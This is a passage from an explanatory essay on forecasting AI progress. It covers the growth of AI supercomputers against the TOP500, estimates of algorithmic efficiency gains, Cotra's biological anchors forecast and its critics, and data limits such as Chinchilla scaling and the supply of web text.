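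The speed of the ten leading machines in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every nine months. Better chips and the use of more chips each increased it by a factor of 1.6 a year. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 NVIDIA chips and a 16-bit peak of about 200 exaflop/s, 57 times Summit's. It needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American households use.

Pilz and colleagues compared this growth with that of the top of the TOP500, which they put at only a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023, using a figure from another paper. That rate can't be right for the whole period, because it would have multiplied the record by about 50,000, and the actual rise was several millionfold. It fits the years since 2015 quite well, so their conclusion that AI machines have been growing much faster still holds for the period they studied.

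Ownership changed just as quickly. Governments and universities' share of the computing power in the dataset fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. (The rest belonged to joint projects.) The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth as much as Colossus. Governments also tend to build a few machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens because it has to serve users as well as train models.

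Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing. It includes 43% of the AI chips that Meta was reported to own, none of Apple's, and less than 4% of the chips that Google makes for itself. For about half of the 25 largest training runs, they couldn't find a machine that might have been used. One unreported machine could therefore change the ranking in any given year.

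The shift to private ownership is more reliable than the ranking, because governments publish details of their computers more readily than companies do, so the true private share is probably higher than 80%. The growth rate is harder to defend, since it depends on which of the largest machines companies chose to announce, but it hasn't proved too high so far. Extending the trend gave a machine equivalent to 500,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for June 2026 and a million for June 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, in Memphis, was equivalent to 1.5 million.

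Even these machines spend only part of their time on the training runs that make news. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned machine was consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training run required. Companies use the rest for experiments, smaller models and answering users' questions. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI developers probably have less than half of the world's AI computing, though Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing theirs faster than the world as a whole.

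This is the same kind of slack that AI researchers used after 2012, but on a much larger scale. It helps explain how training compute can grow fivefold a year while the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Once the leading developers have most of the world's AI chips, their computing power will no longer be able to grow faster than the supply.

### What the TOP500 leaves out

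Almost none of this growth appears in the TOP500. Running the benchmark takes a machine away from paying work, and companies also have a competitive reason to stay off the list. Some announce a large system in a blog post to impress investors and customers, but they would rather keep rivals from knowing how many others they have.

Microsoft is an exception. Its Eagle system, part of Azure, is seventh on the June 2026 list with 561 petaflop/s. Eagle has 14,400 H100 chips, so each contributes about 39 teraflop/s on Linpack. If Colossus, which is not on the list, did equally well per chip, its 200,000 chips would have scored nearly 8 exaflop/s in March 2025, more than four times El Capitan's score and three and a half times LineShine's today. Such a large machine would probably lose some efficiency, but it could lose two thirds of that score and still beat LineShine. So the computer in first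 place is very likely not the fastest in the world even at Linpack.

Chinese owners stopped submitting new systems in 2022 for political reasons. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the US often sanctioned the companies and computing centres behind newly announced Chinese supercomputers, because US officials suspected military use. In October 2022 the US also restricted exports of AI chips to China, which gave anyone with smuggled chips another reason not to disclose their systems.

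In June 2026, LineShine, which TOP500 describes as previously unlisted, became the first Chinese system to take first place in the ranking since 2017. The record for the world's fastest computer can therefore depend on when a government chooses to publicize a machine rather than keep it secret.

Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that China had 18 systems on the November list, the seventh most of any country, while the United States had 163. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, China ranked second in AI computing, with about 15% of the total to America's 75%. Anyone who judged national strength in AI by the number of machines on the TOP500 would badly underestimate China.

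At 27 new systems every six months, replacing all 500 would take more than nine years. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the record low to demand from AI data centres, which are taking up the new hardware. If he is right, the boom in AI computing is now one of the things slowing turnover in the TOP500.

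## Algorithms and the falling cost of a given ability

The forecasters' last assumption was that the software would be ready when the hardware was, or soon after. Most of them predicted a separate date for the software and treated the amount of computing that human-level AI needs as fixed. But better software also reduces that amount. A program that does the same job with a tenth of the arithmetic has the same effect as a computer ten times as fast.

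Progress of this kind can match progress in hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on programs that solve large logic puzzles. Programs from 2019 running on 1999 computers solved about as many puzzles as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers. The TOP500 does not measure such improvements in software.

### Measuring better algorithms

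Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching that level on a task took 10^18 FLOP in one year and 10^17 FLOP four years later, algorithms for that task improved tenfold.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared how much compute different networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy at image recognition. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. They trained newer networks, mostly from public code, until each reached that accuracy, and counted the FLOP used. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed seven years earlier. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as much arithmetic.

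The compute needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law in its original form would have made the same training only 11 times cheaper over those seven years.

The 44-fold figure is inexact because it depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

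Better algorithms and more computing multiply each other, so forecasters often combine them into one number, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × (FLOP needed with the base year's methods ÷ FLOP needed with current methods)

The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and by 2018 the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two factors and got 7.5 million, which means someone using only 2012 methods would have needed that many times the compute of the largest 2012 run to match the best systems of 2018.

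They called this part of their paper speculative, since it applies a gain measured on image recognition to programs that play Go or translate text. But they thought a factor of 25 was more likely too low than too high. In translation they had found a 61-fold gain in only three years. Their method also measures gains only after somebody has reached the chosen level, so it misses whatever made that level possible. They guessed that scaling up an older game-playing program to match AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top Go professional, could have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

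### Faster progress in language models

Ho and colleagues compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They fitted an equation in which a model's errors fall as it gets more weights and more training text, and a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as enlarging both by a fixed percentage. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

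Better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given ability by an estimated factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. However, the data contain no directly observed algorithmic gain of even 10,000-fold, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything like the compute used in 2023.

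Older tests of language ability have also become too easy for recent models, which makes it difficult to compare models over long periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model gets a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and a model gets about 50% on a benchmark when the two scores are equal. Models of very different ability can then be compared even if they never took the same test.

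To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, the researchers estimated how much capability extra compute adds when nothing else changes. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each released in several sizes with the same training recipe. Within a generation, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Among the most capable models, algorithms alone added 0.297 points a year, the same as multiplying compute by about six each year (*e*^(0.297/0.168)).

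This central estimate is based on only twelve Llama models. The second generation alone gives a gain of fourfold a year and the third gives twentyfold, a difference the researchers couldn't explain. Their full range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher range, 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and it includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Some of these gains may not come from better algorithms. Developers can train a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model's training total then omits the compute used for the large one. Ho and colleagues excluded such models for this reason.

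Finished models have become cheaper to run as well. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Among models that anyone can download, and with the fall in hardware prices removed, that cost fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the eight-month halving time and a 2025 guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three figures are close, but they confirm one another only weakly, because the cost of running a model and the cost of training one can change at different rates.

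### Gains that appear only at large scale

All the training estimates so far assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute whether the training run is large or small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the period. They could account for a gain of less than tenfold. When they added other papers' estimates for the inventions they hadn't tested, the total was still below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

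Most of the missing gain seems to come from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, a change that matters more as models grow. The LSTM, the standard language model before 2017, is a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, compares all the words in a passage directly and is the basis of nearly every current language model. Gundlach and colleagues found that their Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than their LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

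Extending both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text gives another 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and everything else counted gives 2.6-fold. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

This is a very long extrapolation. Their largest model had 29 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and a small error in the slope of either curve becomes a large one by 2023. Hardly anyone has tried to train large LSTMs well, so better training settings might also narrow the gap. Still, the gap did widen within the range they measured.

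| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training to AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training to predict text, rebuilt from experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training to predict text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training to a given score across 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
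| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The rate also depends on the old method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains ever larger models of one modern design, spending more on compute without inventing anything. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

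Whether the supercomputers of 2005 were fast enough depends partly on the algorithms they would have run. Blue Gene/L would have needed 38 years to train GPT-3 with the methods of 2020. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, the methods of 2026 would cut that to 19 days. But GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found doesn't apply to it. The other gains they counted come to about tenfold by 2023, which would cut the 38 years to about four. The true figure could lie between these estimates or outside them. On any of these estimates, a lack of both software and hardware held AI back in 2005.

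### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast that fixed most of the faults in the older argument. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world like that of the industrial revolution. It used the total computation needed for training instead of a computer's speed, and considered how much a developer might spend instead of which computers a weapons laboratory owned. It also had a separate term for better algorithms.

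Cotra started with Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. She assumed that a neural network built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much computing power to do the same work. That implied about 3 × 10^14 weights, some 1,700 times as many as in GPT-3. She estimated from how data needs had grown with network size that the network would have to learn from roughly 10^13 examples.

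The cost of each example depends on what she called the horizon, the time that the network has to act before it can find out how well it did. Guessing the next word takes about a second, while a research project may take a year. Her central estimate came to about 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon. Since she didn't know which horizon was right, she gave weight to several, and added three other comparisons with biology:

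| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's computation up to age 32 | 10^24, before an upward adjustment | 5% |
| Brain-like network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^30 to 10^33 | 20% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 10^33 to 10^36 | 30% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^36 to 10^39 | 15% |
| Network with as few weights as the genome could specify | Slightly above the short-horizon figure | 10% |
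| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the forecast, the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

Cotra also expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending doubling every two years and the price of computing halving every two and a half. *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

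Four years after Cotra moved her median forecast up to 2040, even that date looks late to many people. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) concluded that Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computing but had badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed they would improve by about 30% a year, and later estimates put the figure at about 200%.

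Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 68% a year, and lengthened it to between two and three years. She reasoned that researchers couldn't aim directly at transformative AI as they could at a fixed image benchmark, and that it might also need progress on several separate problems. This was a sensible worry, but Hernandez and Brown had given reasons to adjust in the opposite direction, including much faster gains in translation. Cotra acknowledged that this part of her work was weak, writing that "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

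Alexander took his numbers from John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model against what had happened. Davidson's model added the effect of AI systems that help with AI research. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold growth, combining a 3.6-fold increase in training compute with a 3.0-fold gain from better algorithms. Algorithms explain about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which both models ignored.

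A gap this large between growth rates matters more than the choice of anchor. Suppose transformative AI needs 10^12 times the effective compute of GPT-3. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, developers would get there in nearly 22 years, but at 10.7-fold a year it would take less than 12. Making the requirement 1,000 times larger adds only about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster.

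Crox needed two changes to Davidson's model to get a date around 2030. Epoch AI's faster growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the effective compute required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because he judged that the systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research work. Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, which overstates the effect of the growth rates. Crox had little data for the 2.5%, so the corrected model is a less clear success for this kind of forecasting than it first seems.

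How close current models are to Cotra's anchors is also unknown, because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. A model trained this year might use 10^26 FLOP, about the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Matching it with 2020 algorithms would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP at Cotra's rate of progress, 7 × 10^28 at threefold a year and 5 × 10^30 at sixfold. The model falls within her shortest-horizon range only at the sixfold rate.

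### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had argued in 2021 that the brain's computation is of very little use in predicting when AI will arrive, because the compute a machine needs depends on how much its designers know. He compared Cotra's forecast to Moravec's, which had also started from the brain. He expected researchers to find a quite different way of building AI before the 2050s, one that nobody could represent as a steady percentage gain in efficiency.

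Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the forecast was meant to set an upper bound on the date, not to pinpoint it. If developers could probably afford to train transformative AI by brute force in the 2050s, then it would probably arrive by then, and a cleverer method would only bring it forward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence, pointing out that people who don't know how to build something may waste far more computation than biology needed, so the estimate might not work as an upper bound.

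Yudkowsky and Cotra were each partly right. Alexander notes that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared by early 2026, and that progress had mostly followed smooth trends in compute, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky also said that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median, either because existing methods worked quickly or because someone found better ones, and this now looks correct. His objection to the anchors mattered less than it seemed to, because the growth rates caused more of the error in the forecast date.

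The blogger Nostalgebraist made a more useful criticism at the time. He observed that Cotra's elaborate model depended heavily on a few rough guesses, and mentioned almost in passing that its figure for algorithms came from one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, later added that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges.

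### Does faster hardware lead to better algorithms?

The old premise that good software appears soon after a fast computer is wrong in its strict form. Its defenders can still make the weaker claim that more computing power makes good algorithms easier to find. Legg made this claim in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, where he called computing power a tool for searching for the right algorithms. He added that with more computing power, the algorithms would not need to be as efficient.

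Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, went further in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. Chess programs built on grandmasters' knowledge lost to programs that searched enormous numbers of moves, and the same pattern appeared in speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, cheaper computing determines which algorithms succeed, though researchers still have to invent them.

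The history of language models fits this quite well. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in text prediction to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to algorithms. However, Kaplan wrote this December that algorithms have mattered more in recent years. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute may explain most of what looks like algorithmic progress. For training runs of only 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that algorithms improved about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

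*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms make AI more capable only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a sudden leap in algorithms would have little effect until developers built more computers.

Gundlach and colleagues think researchers often need large computers to make discoveries, because an invention that works well at large scale can look mediocre in a small experiment. It could even look worse than what it replaces, in which case only someone with a lot of compute would find out that it works.

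But many discoveries have needed little computing power. Google's researchers trained the original Transformer on eight graphics chips in a few days. Peter Barnett (2025) estimated in *Compute requirements for algorithmic innovation in frontier AI models* how much computing power it took to develop 36 techniques used in two recent language models. Eight modern AI chips would have been enough for about half of them. Among the techniques that took substantial computing power, the amount used roughly doubled every year, so discoveries may be starting to require more.

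People also have to divide up the research and combine the results. In a July report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argued that this could hold back progress even if AI systems supplied millions of virtual researchers. Economists now write down the kind of formulas Hanson wanted from Moravec in 1998, but they still disagree about how far computing power can replace researchers.

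## Data as a separate limit

Hanson's second objection to Moravec in March 1998 was about knowledge. Moravec had based his case on fields where programs improved as computers got faster, such as chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by processor speed, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. These researchers blamed slow progress on the huge amount of knowledge that somebody would have to encode. If they were right, Moravec's examples were a biased sample, and faster computers would do little for the rest of AI.

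Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious part of human thought, because most of what people know is unconscious. He estimated that a machine would need 100 terabytes of knowledge, at one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and he expected computers fast enough to match the brain to have about that much memory. But this figure measures only storage capacity, and he had no similar estimate of when anyone could fill that storage with knowledge.

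Moravec cited Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, as evidence that AI improves with processor speed. It ran on a workstation with some extra signal-processing hardware, but it also learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers at Carnegie Mellon. A laboratory with the same computer and no recordings could not have built it.

### Free examples and expensive ones

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) tested how much data mattered for programs that guess which of several easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", belongs in a blank. Training examples needed no hand labeling, since any well-edited text contains the right answers. Researchers usually compared methods for such tasks on a million words or less, but Banko and Brill, who worked at Microsoft, collected a billion.

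Banko and Brill tried four learning methods. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text, and was still rising at a billion words. Letting several programs vote helped when text was scarce, but it made little difference beyond a million words and lowered accuracy on the largest sets. Banko and Brill suggested the field might do better to spend less on algorithms and more on collecting text.

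Most tasks lack a ready supply of examples with correct answers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, attributes the success of machine translation and speech recognition to having such a supply. Both are harder than many other language tasks, but people translate documents and caption television programmes every day for their own reasons, leaving a huge number of examples. Hardly anyone diagrams the grammar of sentences except for research, so those examples have to come from paid experts, who are slow and often disagree. Writing knowledge down by hand was even more expensive. Project Halo spent $10,000 a page encoding part of a chemistry textbook as formal rules.

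Halevy and his colleagues also describe a program that removes an unwanted car or person from a photograph and fills the hole with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did badly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions. Their advice on data has held up better than their advice on models. They favoured simple programs that mostly memorised phrases, and large neural networks have since overtaken those.

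### ImageNet

Photographs on the web rarely come with reliable labels. ImageNet, a project led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, set out to label enough of them to cover most English nouns. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by 2014. The contest that AlexNet won used 1,000 of those categories. An older contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010.

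*ImageNet* (2017), a set of slides by the project team, says the team first considered using students to check the images. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images in each, three people checking every image and a rate of two images a second, the job would have taken about 19 years of nonstop work. Instead, the team hired 49,000 people in 167 countries between 2007 and 2010 through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The work didn't depend much on processor speed, because its pace was set by how fast people could check images. It also took some stubbornness, as a mentor had told Li, "You've taken this idea way too far," according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

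AlexNet needed a dataset of this size because it had 60 million weights. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so the labels on 1.2 million training images supplied about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per weight. With so little information, a network can memorise its training images and then fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that overfitting was a serious problem even with 1.2 million images. They reduced it by training on shifted and mirrored copies of each picture and by switching off random neurons during training. A network that size trained on PASCAL's 20,000 images would probably have done very badly on new ones, whatever computer it ran on.

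The images weren't enough on their own either. Every team in the 2012 contest had them, and the second-best entry still had an error rate of 26.2%, against AlexNet's 15.3%. Looking back, Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that the neural networks of the 1980s had lacked "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2017) observed that computing power and the size of networks had kept growing since 2012, while the available image datasets had not kept up.

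### What happens when the text stays the same

Language models avoid the cost of labelling in the same way as Banko and Brill. The model predicts the next token, and the text contains the answer. This makes it easy to train models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula to the results, known as a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this one:

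loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Loss measures how badly the model predicts. A loss of 2 means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not entirely predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text.

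Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's team had let their fitting software stop too early. They reconstructed the data from a published chart and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. These constants give a rough idea of what would have happened if OpenAI had put more computing into GPT-3:

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
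|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10^23 | 2.009 |
| 10 times larger, same text | 1.75 trillion | 300 billion | 3 × 10^24 | 1.976 |
| 100 times larger, same text | 17.5 trillion | 300 billion | 3 × 10^25 | 1.961 |
| 1,000 times larger, same text | 175 trillion | 300 billion | 3 × 10^26 | 1.955 |
| Infinitely large, same text | No limit | 300 billion | No limit | 1.949 |
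| Same size, 10 times the text | 175 billion | 3 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 1.933 |

With 300 billion tokens, the third term stays at 0.132 however large the model gets, so the loss cannot fall below 1.949. Ten times as much computing, used entirely to train on new text, brings the loss below that floor. The larger models in the table are far outside the range Hoffmann's team tested, and the formula assumes that a model sees each token only once, so the third decimal place means little. But any formula of this form has a floor, and a forecaster who knew only the amount of computing couldn't tell how close a model was to it.

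### Chinchilla and after

Around 2021, developers were making models larger without giving them more text. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion weights and a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion were all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. This followed a 2020 scaling law from OpenAI, under which a developer with ten times the computing budget should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, for the same increase in budget.

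To test this, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had only 70 billion weights but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Professional-level forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. This is only one pair of large models, but the gap is wide, and no measure of hardware or training compute would have predicted it.

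Chinchilla used 20 tokens per weight, which became a popular rule of thumb. Developers now often train on far more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text takes less computing to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) describes a model with 7 billion weights that trains on 276 billion tokens and then handles 200 billion tokens for its users. A model with 5.4 billion weights could match its quality by training on 367 billion tokens, and would need 2.6% less computing in total. The saving and the amount of training text needed both grow with the number of users.

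### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) estimated the supply of web text from the size of Google's index. The index has about 250 billion pages, each with around 7,000 bytes of plain text, at four bytes to a token. The paper put the total at 510 trillion tokens, though it could be from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but developers can use it several times before the benefit runs out. After both adjustments, the effective supply is about 400 trillion tokens.

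The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the effective supply in about 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032, which has now begun. They would have nearly 60 trillion tokens by mid-2026. Villalobos and colleagues expected the web's text to grow much more slowly, by at most 10% a year, or about a fifth over those two years. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from April 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens, some of them written by earlier Qwen models.

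Running out of new text would not stop progress at once. In 2023, Dario Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would halt the scaling of AI at 10%. By Besiroglu's constants, 400 trillion tokens would lower the floor on loss to 1.827, only 0.01 above E, so even a second web's worth of similar text would hardly improve a model's predictions. Models would then be short of data on things people rarely write down, such as every step of a long project, including the mistakes.

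When Moravec and Bostrom made their forecasts, people had not yet written most of the text that today's language models learn from. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole web held 21 terabytes in 2000. Even if all of that had been plain text, it would have been about 5 trillion tokens, half the size of a large training set in 2024.

### Turning computing power into data

If a computer can produce its own training examples, more computing means more data. AlphaGo Zero did this by playing Go against itself. The rules determined who had won, so the number of examples depended only on how many games its developers could run.

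The usual doubt about this approach, as stated in ImageNet's slides, is that machine-made datasets "can only match the best algorithms of the time". Banko and Brill ran into this problem in 2001, when they trained ten versions of a program on a million correctly labelled words, used them to label more text, and kept the examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million extra words, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million. A billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%. When they kept every label, adding 500 million words lowered accuracy to 76%. Filtering by agreement helped, but the ten versions had learned from much the same text and often made the same mistakes.

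The limit doesn't apply when something other than the model can check its answers. A computer can compare the result of a maths problem with the known answer, run a program against tests, or verify a formal proof. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that learned this way without worked solutions from people. It produced many attempts at each problem, a simple program checked them, and training made the successful approaches more likely. Its score on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

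By the usual estimate, a model takes roughly two FLOP per weight to generate a token and six to train on it. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the developer trains only on the successes, each useful token takes 20 FLOP per weight to generate and 26 in total, compared with 6 for human text. At one success in a thousand, the total is about 2,000. If the model never succeeds, more computing produces no successful examples, so developers need a supply of problems that are hard but not too hard.

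For mathematics and programming, hardware is now a better signal of AI progress than it was when Chinchilla came out. This still depends on people writing good problems and on tests that a model can't pass by cheating. Much other work, such as writing a business plan, has no quick test. If another AI model does the grading, its errors can enter the training data, much as happened in 2001.

Collecting data is even harder for robots, because practice in the real world can't be sped up. Simulators help, but only with the parts of the world they reproduce accurately. Moravec told Hanson that bigger AI systems would need far more "experimentation and data gathering" than anyone had managed, and he hoped a growing commercial robot industry would pay for it. He expected robots with the physical skill of a lizard by 2010.

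## What makes a hardware figure a good leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the thing it is used to predict. Building permits are a good leading indicator of new houses because nearly every house needs a permit and builders usually finish within a couple of years. The speed of the fastest supercomputer was a poor leading indicator of AI progress, even though forecasters predicted the speed itself very well.

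### Six factors and their growth

The effective compute behind a model is a product of six numbers:

effective training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × share of time given to training × duration × algorithmic gain

Reflection's Beam model trained at an average of 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is the product of the first four factors. Three weeks at that rate comes to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the algorithmic gain over six years is 3^6, or 729, so a developer using 2020 methods would have needed about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the same result.

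The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so growth rates add when measured on a logarithmic scale. The table gives them in powers of ten, with recent rates from Pilz and colleagues for the hardware and from Epoch AI for the rest. Utilisation and the share of time are assumed to stay the same.

| Factor | Growth per year | Powers of ten per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 0.20 |
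| Peak speed per chip | 1.6 times | 0.20 |
| Utilisation | None | 0 |
| Share of time given to training | None | 0 |
| Duration | 1.4 times | 0.15 |
| Algorithmic gain | 3 times | 0.48 |
| Effective training compute | 10.8 times | 1.03 |

The total is close to the 10.7-fold growth in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which splits the hardware into spending and price instead. A forecaster who tracks only chip speed sees about a fifth of the growth. The forecast could still be accurate if the other factors kept a steady pace, because the forecaster could add 0.83 powers of ten for each year. It goes wrong when another factor changes pace and nobody has forecast that factor separately, as happened when AI researchers began using many more chips after 2010.

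Suppose a forecaster relies on a hardware figure that grows 1.9-fold a year, as the top Linpack speed did until 2008, while training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, roughly its pace since 2010. After ten years, the forecaster expects training compute to have grown 1.9^10, or about 610-fold. It has instead grown 4.5^10, or about 3.4 million-fold, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 5,500. Growth of 3.4 million-fold would take more than 23 years at 1.9-fold a year. This error grows with the length of the forecast, unlike the fixed delay caused by a wrong estimate of the brain's speed.

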